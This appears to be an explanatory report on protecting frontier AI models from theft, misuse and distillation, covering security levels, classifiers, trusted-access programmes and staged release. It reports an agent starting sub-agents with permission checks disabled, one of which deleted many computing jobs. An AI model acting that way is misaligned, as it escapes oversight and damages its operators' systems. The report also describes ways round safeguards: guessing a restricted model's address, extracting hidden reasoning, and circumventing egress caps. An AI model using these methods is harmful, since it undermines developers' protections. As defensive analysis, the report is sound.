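RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number was reduced to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Automated accounts also matter because an intruder can exploit a program's permissions as easily as a person's.

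Most people who work with a model do not need to read its weights. A hardened interface lets more people work with the model without giving them the ability to take it. For example, a researcher can use a small, closely reviewed program to run 500 test questions and return the answers, and the program has no command for copying the weights.

For tasks that require the weights themselves, a developer can require approval from two people, so that a single bribed employee or hijacked account is not enough to gain access. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing this rule with cryptography, so that each person holds only part of the secret that unlocks the weights. Two people can still collude, and general US government guidance on such controls suggests rotating the duty to make that harder. Two-person approval also does not stop an intruder who bypasses it through a software flaw.

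### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are far larger than most trade secrets, which helps the defender. A developer can cap the rate at which data leaves the computers that hold the weights. The time needed to take a full copy is the file size divided by that rate.

With transfers limited to 10 megabytes a second, copying an illustrative two-terabyte model takes about 2.3 days. Lowering the limit to 100 kilobytes a second extends this to about 231 days, so an intruder has to stay unnoticed for much longer.

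A copying time of 231 days may still be too short against a state, since RAND reports that most long-running intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Making the copy take ten years would require a limit of about 6.3 kilobytes a second. A thief could also compress the weights by storing each one with a quarter as many bits, which would cut the time to 58 days with some loss of quality. Even without compression, a thief who found ten connections that each allow 100 kilobytes a second could finish in 23 days.

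The cap has to be in hardware to work against a strong attacker, because an intruder who controls the computers could change a software setting. Even a perfect cap does not stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, corrupting the model, or using it without removing it. It does little against theft of anything small, such as passwords or research ideas. It also does not prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, which a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI addresses.

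Whether a cap on outgoing data disrupts legitimate work depends on how much other data has to leave the system. If a token takes about four bytes of text, a cap of 100 kilobytes a second allows roughly 25,000 tokens a second across all users. That could be generous for an internal research model and far too little for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts debated this defence heatedly, and their opposing views can each be accurate for different systems. Some called it extremely useful and almost harmless to legitimate use, while others said it was ineffective and would do severe harm.

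Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025, among more than 100 security controls. It has since set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company has not published the rates it allows, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for its models.

### Encryption during use

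Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them before using them. An intruder who controls the host computer may then be able to read the decrypted weights.

Confidential computing closes most of this gap by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. The chip runs only approved, digitally signed software, blocks the host from accessing the protected memory, and re-encrypts data before it leaves. It can also produce a cryptographic proof of its identity and settings, which another machine checks before sending it anything secret.

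RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. By 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the host's processor for some protections, and commercial designs were not intended to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also combine individually permitted operations to leak the weights.

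### Insiders, suppliers and tests

RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. An insider-threat programme brings together security, legal and HR staff to look for warning signs, such as unusual downloads or a worsening dispute at work, and to suspend access quickly. At SL4 the developer also occasionally tests employees' integrity.

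Thiergart and colleagues propose that private companies sort jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Every employee would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the two highest levels would add interviews with the employee and with references. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Companies have less power to vet people than governments do, however. They can use only lawful private sources, and privacy law in California and Illinois may restrict the monitoring that follows.

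AI agents now have insider access too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's monitoring did not cover that employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An agent that only read files might have gone unnoticed. The company has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass, though its offline monitoring still has gaps on sensitive clusters.

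Weak security at a supplier can expose a developer's weights even when the developer's own security is good. At SL3 a developer expects its suppliers' security to match its own, and at SL4 it audits the source code of the hardware used on its devices. Cloud providers are especially difficult because they run the machines that hold the weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* correctly argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than its cloud provider. The post interprets Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage teams as including teams at the companies that host its models, but the wording is somewhat ambiguous, and the post infers weakness without demonstrating a theft.

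Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in, show whether the defences work together. SL2 requires outside reviews. At SL3, the developer gives an elite team generous funding and access to its designs and code, and asks the team to test what an insider could do. At SL4, testers with intelligence-agency experience try to extract the weights.

These tests can expose weaknesses. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July 2026. RAND counts an attack on one route as successful if it brings the intruder closer to the weights, even if other barriers remain. The break-in may have met that definition, but it does not show that Hacktron could have taken a model.

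### The draft standard for SL5

RAND described SL5 but did not say how to build it. The first detailed attempt to do so comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from AI companies and specialists from government. Its draft standard, version 0.1, is dated March 2026 and became more widely available in May. The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to operate at that level now. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

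A developer following the standard does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and little else. Only tested and signed code runs there, so researchers cannot write programs interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives under guard.

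The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have controlled double-door entrances, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present. Metal enclosures around the most sensitive machines weaken escaping radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

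Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what the standard would cost, but they acknowledge some of the ways it would hinder research. Training one model across several distant sites may become infeasible, because the sites would need to exchange more data than the cap allows. Developers have to negotiate security features with chipmakers before the chips exist. And if the network has no outside connections, a developer cannot use it to serve the public. That last restriction matters less in the standard's main use case, a company close to automating AI research, because such a company would get more of a model's value from using it internally. To keep that research moving, the standard lets models run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, under looser rules.

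A developer could satisfy the whole of the current draft and still not be at SL5, because the draft omits many ordinary controls that a later version will add. It also sets no figure for the cap on outgoing data and includes no measures specifically against misaligned models, although many defences against spies would help. It requires screening of all incoming data for hidden attacks on AI systems, but states that current screening cannot stop a sophisticated attacker. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough, whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, and whether having the company's own security chief certify each site gives real assurance.

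### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

A competitor that can steal a developer's methods for making better models does not need the developer's weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to these methods. Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or more capable. From 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a thief who stole two years of insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power.

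Defences suited to weights protect insights poorly. Weights are a huge file on a few servers, whereas an insight may be only a few lines of code and also exists in documents, chat messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Under the 100-kilobyte-a-second cap, a 50-kilobyte document could be sent out in half a second, and an employee could explain the idea in conversation without sending any data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human intelligence and other non-cyber threats as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

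Their main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that few people know a whole method. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, with divisions that grow stricter from ISL2 upwards. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and an insider-threat programme. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might have to move researchers into isolated facilities and restrict their travel and communication.

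A company can choose different security levels for its weights and insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. To protect its insights, it still needs adequate weight security first, because someone who steals a model may be able to work out how the company built it. Researchers make progress by talking to one another, so strictly limiting who can share insights hinders their work more than locking down a server does. Companies will probably protect their weights better than their insights for some time.

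### Where developers stand in 2026

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers that its current security standard, ASL-3, is meant to stop. The list includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new, tailored attacks. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could withstand those attackers (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). The company named ten controls in that report but blacked out caveats on six, so readers cannot tell which six have known limitations.

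Anthropic also says it made security a company-wide priority in April 2026. It reports that it reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights, required internal services to verify one another, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October, sets a target of achieving "a strong majority" of a longer list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Amodei has postponed the company's next pretraining run until January, partly to protect weights. Unless Anthropic extends the delay, the new weights will exist before the July target date.

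Outsiders place the leading companies in about the same position. Thiergart's personal estimate in May 2025, based on contact with the companies, was that most frontier developers were completing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps trying parts of SL4 and some well behind. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. All three articles rely on the Financial Times story and its unnamed sources,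 so they count as one piece of evidence.

Still, the outside rating is consistent with Anthropic's own statement, since SL3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and ordinary insiders, and Anthropic says it can do roughly that. If the rating is right, a capable state service that made a serious effort could probably steal either company's weights.

Anthropic thinks the whole industry should protect model weights better. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic's policy cites RAND's SL4 and recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

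### Whether a company can hold out against a state

There is a serious case that no company can protect its model weights from a determined and capable state. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security includes US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. In 2024 RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from such a state. Some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operations, while others thought the measures in RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) would be enough against any attacker. Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement because successful thefts usually stay secret.

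Even if the pessimists are right about SL5, lower levels are still worth having. Criminal gangs and terrorists also want powerful models, and SL3 should stop most of them. SL4 would force a state to use one of its rare top-priority operations instead of one of the more than 100 routine ones it can run each year. The protection has to cover every route, however, because an attacker who can't break a developer's encryption can exploit its careless hiring instead. The benefit of SL4 shrinks as models improve, because a system that could automate AI research is the sort of target for which a state would reserve its best people.

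The objection about speed is harder to dismiss. Thiergart, who wants SL5 to become possible, warns that the extreme compartmentalisation common in government would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that government clearances are too slow for an industry with many foreign staff. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks very powerful AI may arrive.

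Harjas replies that racing ahead without protection from states makes no sense, since a stolen model would wipe out the lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. As a rough calculation, suppose strict security slows a company by 10% for a year, delaying it by about five weeks, and a theft would erase a lead of 26 weeks. On average, the security then preserves more of the lead than it gives up if it lowers the chance of theft by more than 20 percentage points. The case for security is stronger if we also count the harm a thief could do with an unguarded model, but companies competing with one another have less reason to count harm to outsiders.

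That gap is one argument for government help. Another is that some of the necessary tools belong to governments. Thiergart and colleagues point to stronger encryption devices, trusted chip factories and deeper background checks, which a private company may be unable to obtain alone. They also suggest that intelligence agencies could test companies' defences, and that governments could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building rules to companies that reach SL4 or SL5. Such help requires some trust in the government that gives it. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil.

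On balance, developers have good reason to reach SL4 quickly and to begin the slow preparations for SL5, even if they are not certain they will need it. A shielded building can be left partly unused, and there would be no time to build one in the month when a model turns out to be dangerous. Estimates of how much SL5 would slow research are still mostly guesswork. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built prototype isolated environments and was running real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, though it had not added matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that it is less sceptical than it was in May.

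## Controlling who may use a model and for what

A developer that keeps its model's weights secure must still guard against misuse by customers, who send millions of requests a day through the API. Attackers and defenders often send much the same requests, so the developer applies several imperfect checks before a user receives an answer.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose an engineer has repaired a publicly known flaw in the software behind a company's website. To test the repair, the engineer asks a model to write a program that exploits the flaw.

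A provider first controls access through user accounts. To open one, it may ask for only an email address and a payment card, or for a passport or business registration. Identity checks keep out people the provider has already banned and give it someone to hold responsible. They don't reveal what a user intends, and they fail when someone borrows or steals a login.

Usage limits cap how much one account can send in a given time. Most legitimate users will probably never reach them. The limits slow down automated misuse, but they don't stop an attacker who needs only one good answer, and attackers can get around them by using many accounts.

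Next, an input classifier scans the request. It works best when the wording makes the danger plain. It may block the engineer or pass a harmful request whose wording doesn't reveal its purpose.

If a request gets through the outer screening, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a rare measurement of refusal training on its own. The company tested how often its models would help with advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on, and 2.0% for approved users who had the outer screening removed. Refusal training alone therefore stopped nearly all of the requests, although the test did not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

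An output classifier then scans the model's answer. It can catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question, but it will miss information that becomes harmful only when the user combines it with material from other sources.

Human reviewers read some of the flagged conversations afterwards and can weigh context that a classifier handles badly, such as whether the engineer's employer owns the website. But they are slow and expensive, and by the time they read a conversation the user may already have the answer.

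Finally, the provider can warn, restrict or close the account. That stops further misuse from the account but not from a new one. The provider also often has to act without proof. Drawing on a New York Times report, Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes several users Anthropic cut off this year without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon.

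Several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different requests. Two classifiers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their failures were unrelated. If the same disguised requests get past both, together they still miss 5%.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That produces 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones (0.001 × 9,999,900), so fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. This is called a base-rate problem. Malicious requests are so rare that even a tiny error rate on legitimate ones produces far more false alarms than true ones. For half the alarms to be real, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 105,000.

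Blocking every request the classifier flags would stop 95 harmful requests a day but also turn away 10,000 honest ones. Having people review every flagged request would take about 840 hours a day at five minutes each, which would require 105 reviewers working eight-hour days.

Two-stage screening reduces the number of alarms that people must review. A larger, more accurate classifier might cost too much to run on 10 million requests, but it would be affordable on the 10,095 that the first classifier flags. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, about 86 true and 200 false alarms remain. About 30% of these are real, and three reviewers can read them all. However, the second classifier would miss nine or ten attacks that the first one caught. The 2% figure is also optimistic, because the requests that wrongly set off the first classifier tend to be the ones that look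 most like attacks. Anthropic described a similar system in 2025, with fast classifiers that block requests as they arrive and more powerful ones that search for jailbreaks afterwards.

The provider can also count alarms by account. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 500,000 accounts sending 20 each, and five of those accounts send all the malicious ones. If reviewers look at every account with three or more alarms in a day, they should find all five attackers and, on average, less than one honest user.

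That calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms fall at random. An engineer who tests security for a living may set off the classifier every day, so the rule would pick out the same honest professionals again and again. This is the best argument for a separate tier of verified users. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms come from security professionals, and the provider verifies them and gives them looser rules. The public tier then has 95 true alarms and 2,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real rises from 0.9% to 4.5%, and the professionals can do their work. But any attacker who gets into the verified tier will also meet fewer obstacles.

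### Anthropic's and OpenAI's schemes for security work

Trusted access means giving vetted users capabilities that the provider blocks for the general public. OpenAI launched such a scheme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Anthropic had started its own by May, and in October it divided the scheme into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

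| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
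| Main checks | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, multifactor login | Evidence of the team's competence, company-controlled devices, background checks | The same security controls and more, plus an in-depth review with the US government |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Every tier still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval loosens only the cyber safeguards, so a user approved for cyber work gets no extra help with virology.

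Anthropic requires members to let it keep their data, with some exemptions, and by default people review the automated flags. Approval covers security work on the member's own systems and independent bug hunting. Members must apply separately to work for clients, and Anthropic may remove any who serve clients without doing so. It may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its seat limit on the developer platform loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

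OpenAI's scheme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorized attacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes an earlier version with three levels of access and shows how the level affected the response to a request much like the engineer's. An ordinary user who asked for a program to exploit a published flaw got a warning, or a refusal with an offer of safer help. A verified defender got the program and a vulnerable test server to try it on. A verified defender who asked to run the attack against a live address also got a refusal. Only the specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, carried out that request.

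That model still frustrated its intended users. It completed only 57.3% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, while its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0%.

Applicants to Daybreak must describe their organisation and intended work, and may have to supply evidence of identity. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and since September they have needed a hardware security key, a physical device that confirms a login. OpenAI also relies on legal attestations and monitoring. It forbids members to resell access, build it into products for customers, or test systems without permission. After approval, an administrator must still switch on access for particular people or projects.

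The same vetting gives users less additional access as models get stronger. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but face the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, where only Red status changes the safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red. This is sensible because a dishonest member could do more harm with a stronger model.

Both schemes are better at establishing who the user is than who owns the target system. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance, but this relies on the applicant's honesty. Vetting therefore deters people who have a reputation and a business to lose. It offers less protection against a patient attacker who has a convincing front company or takes over an honest member's account.

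### Removing the knowledge instead of guarding it

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data leaves less dangerous knowledge for a jailbreak to expose, but the developer then has to train a second model for a vetted laboratory that wants that material. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents a way to get both versions from one training run. The researchers, from AE Studio and Anthropic, call it Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM).

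One method adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each category of dual-use knowledge. On ordinary text, the model trains in the usual way. On a text about virology, the model can still use its general knowledge to make predictions, but training changes only the virology module, so what the model learns about virology is stored there. The developer can later delete that module from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for laboratories. With four modules, each either present or absent, one training run yields 2^4 = 16 versions.

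The researchers tested GRAM in three settings:

- They trained a small model on children's stories sorted by topic. After they removed a topic's module, the model performed almost identically to one trained from scratch without that topic.
- They trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed the ability about as well as never training on the material, and general performance did not suffer. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge with a little further training, GRAM resisted about as well as data filtering did. An "unlearning" method applied after training was easy to reverse.
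- They repeated the work at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the gap between having a module and lacking it widened as the models grew.

The results are promising but early. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could complete a dangerous task, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Some dual-use skills may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate from it. Cybersecurity looks like the hardest case, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program well.

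If GRAM worked at full scale, jailbreaking the public version would yield little, and the base-rate problem would matter less. The developer would still have to decide who gets the full version, and anyone who stole the weights with all the modules in place would have that version too.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its skill at attacking software. Only the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing important software, were supposed to have access, but a small group of outsiders was using the model that same day.

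The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* relays a Bloomberg report of 21 April. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. Its members guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, they used information that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. One member also worked for an Anthropic contractor, and this person's access helped the group get in.

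The group used the model regularly for two weeks and showed screenshots and a live demonstration to Bloomberg. Its members reportedly acted out of curiosity and carried out no cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own core systems. This account is compatible with the later account that contractors improperly obtained a key, if the group got in by using that key at the guessed address.

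An unpublished address is a weak barrier, especially when it follows a pattern people can guess. The server also has to check whether each credential is allowed to use the model requested. If the contractor had no need for Mythos, its credentials should not have worked there, even with the correct address.

Each vendor also brings in people the developer has never vetted. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Even if 3,000 people had access and each had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance of at least one leak would be 95% (1 − 0.999^3000). Lindner also concluded that China must already have broken in, but gave no evidence.

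Misuse classifiers were unlikely to expose this group, because they detect dangerous requests and the group's members were apparently just trying out the model. A developer can identify such users only by monitoring who connects, from which device and through which network. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of the access, which suggests that its own monitoring had not found it first.

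The rules for Red Team Access address several of these weaknesses. Members must use company accounts and company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing connections and carry out background checks. An outside testing firm must apply in its own name. Short-lived credentials also help, since a key that expires after seven days would have cut off a thief halfway through those two weeks, but they wouldn't stop an employee who could get a new key.

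### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire part of a model's ability without stealing anything from a server. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and fine-tunes the student on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model write thousands of exercises for training the student.

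Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling somebody else's model is disputed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "the systematic and unauthorized use of one model's outputs or reasoning" to train or improve another.

Safeguards that examine one request at a time are nearly useless against distillation attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst, which any customer might send. The campaign becomes recognizable only when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts. In February, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese laboratories, figures that Lawfare repeats. Those figures average about 670 exchanges per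 account, which a legitimate customer who uses the model heavily could easily reach.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies said the six had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique but objected to the misuse of accounts, the disguised connections and the evasion of providers' controls. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

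OpenAI disclosed three weeks later that it had also been the target of a campaign. The operators had been trying since July to extract its model's protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI leaves out of the final answer. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that they used more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out.

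OpenAI treats model distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises the company's November report. In OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. OpenAI has since added checks that stop reasoning from leaking, and the success rate of one kind of extraction in its tests fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, 2,000 of every million attempts would still succeed, so OpenAI also has to find and close the accounts behind them.

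People disagree about how much distillation matters. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up its own development. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, called the distillation campaigns deliberate and industrial in an April memo. But he said the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copies' abilities may not hold up as providers get better at stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

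The evidence for large-scale copying is fairly strong, although the most detailed figures come from companies that compete with the accused. There is only weak evidence about how copying affected the Chinese models' performance. Counts of accounts and tokens don't show how good those models would have been without it, and OpenAI's experiment compared two kinds of distillation but didn't test a model trained without distillation. A better test would train the same student model with and without the copied answers.

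Even an imperfect copy of a model may be dangerous if misused. Kratsios warned that people who distill a model can remove the original's protections. The original developer has no more control over the copy than over stolen weights. A copy with most of the original's hacking skill and none of its refusals could be more useful to a criminal than the original.

### What the controls cost honest users

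The most direct drawback is the loss of privacy. An applicant to Anthropic's scheme may have to show a passport and take a live selfie, and then accept that employees can read flagged conversations. Security teams also face a practical risk, because their conversations may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems, which makes the provider's stored logs a target for attackers. Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones keep the data in cloud storage they control. The storage plan seems a good compromise if automated monitoring can still work there.

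Researchers also lose time when models block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models, and Anthropic warns its verified members that permitted work may still be blocked. Hiding a model's reasoning helps protect against distillation, but O'Shei objects that it removes what is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, so a customer may notice only after the agent has done damage. This is a serious objection, and the problem affects honest customers far more often than copyists.

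People who test a model's safeguards can be mistaken for criminals, because looking for a jailbreak and using one are hard to tell apart in the logs. A safe harbour is a company's written promise not to ban or sue people who test its systems in good faith, stay within stated limits and report what they find. The published guides to the two trusted-access schemes cover work on systems that the member owns or has permission to test, but don't mention attacking the provider's own safeguards.

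Companies invite some outsiders to test their models. In November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its models to challenge its defences. But a company that chooses its testers can exclude its critics, and a safe harbour would protect testers it did not invite. Attackers would claim to be researchers, so this protection should depend on conduct the company can check, such as reporting findings promptly and not harming other people's systems, rather than on what someone says after being caught. A provider could still suspend an account while it investigated.

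Large organisations can meet the requirements for Red Team Access more easily than small ones. A large bank, for example, already has the necessary certificates, managed devices and security staff. Anthropic gives smaller testing firms another route, but they need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Independent researchers cannot apply for the tier.

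Foreign organisations can do little about some of the factors that count against them when they apply for access. In the October version of its guide, Anthropic says it considers the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone will divert the capabilities or could compel access. It is also more cautious when the work mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, because a government that can order a company to hand over its login can bypass the vetting. But a hospital in such a country runs much the same software as an American hospital and has to defend it against the same criminals.

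Under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion in September to subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. A subsidy helps a small water company that cannot afford the service, but not an applicant the provider considers ineligible.

Strict checks are justified for models that will attack a live system on request, because one dishonest member could do great damage and relatively few people need such models. They are much harder to justify for defensive work, where they affect many more honest people and generally available models can already do a good part of the job. Anthropic's two-day target for the lowest tier roughly follows this reasoning. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but the company itself judges the new application. Independent appeals and published rejection rates, by country and by size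 of organisation, would make it possible to tell whether the checks are stopping attackers or mainly shutting out defenders with fewer documents.

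## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available to successively wider groups, deciding before each step when to widen access. Each group can reveal problems that a smaller one would miss. If defenders get the model before attackers do, they can also use the time to fix their software.

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company worried about fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four sizes, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Two outside researchers released their own copy of the largest size in August, more than two months before OpenAI did. Each release put weights online permanently, so OpenAI could pause between releases but not undo them. Developers now more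 often offer one model to increasingly large groups through an API, which they can still close.

### Five steps and the conditions for moving on

Developers often skip or merge some of these steps.

| Step | Who gains access | What the developer learns | What should be true before the next step | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and the company's own agents | How the model behaves in real work, and which dangerous abilities it has | Tests of dangerous abilities are complete, and internal security is adequate | Yes, except for harm already done |
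| Outside testers | A few specialists, sometimes from governments | Whether skilled strangers can get past the safeguards | The developer has dealt with the serious weaknesses they found | Yes, but testers remember what they learned |
| Trusted partners | Dozens or hundreds of vetted organisations | How much the model helps defenders, and how long repairs take | Defenders have made the important repairs, or the safeguards reliably keep the ability from attackers | Mostly: it can close accounts but not recall answers |
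| General API access | Anyone who can open an account | How people misuse the model at scale | The model would be acceptably safe with no safeguards at all | Partly: it can shut down the service, but the answers have spread further |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone, permanently | How others adapt the model, if they publish their work | There is no further step | No |

Small groups of testers tend to miss rare problems. Suppose one user in 100,000 would think of a particular jailbreak. The chance that at least one of 50 testers finds it is about 0.05%, and with 10,000 people at partner organisations the chance is about 10%. Out of 10 million public users, about 100 would find it. Expert testers do better than ordinary users, but a developer should still expect to see problems that testing missed when it opens the API to the public.

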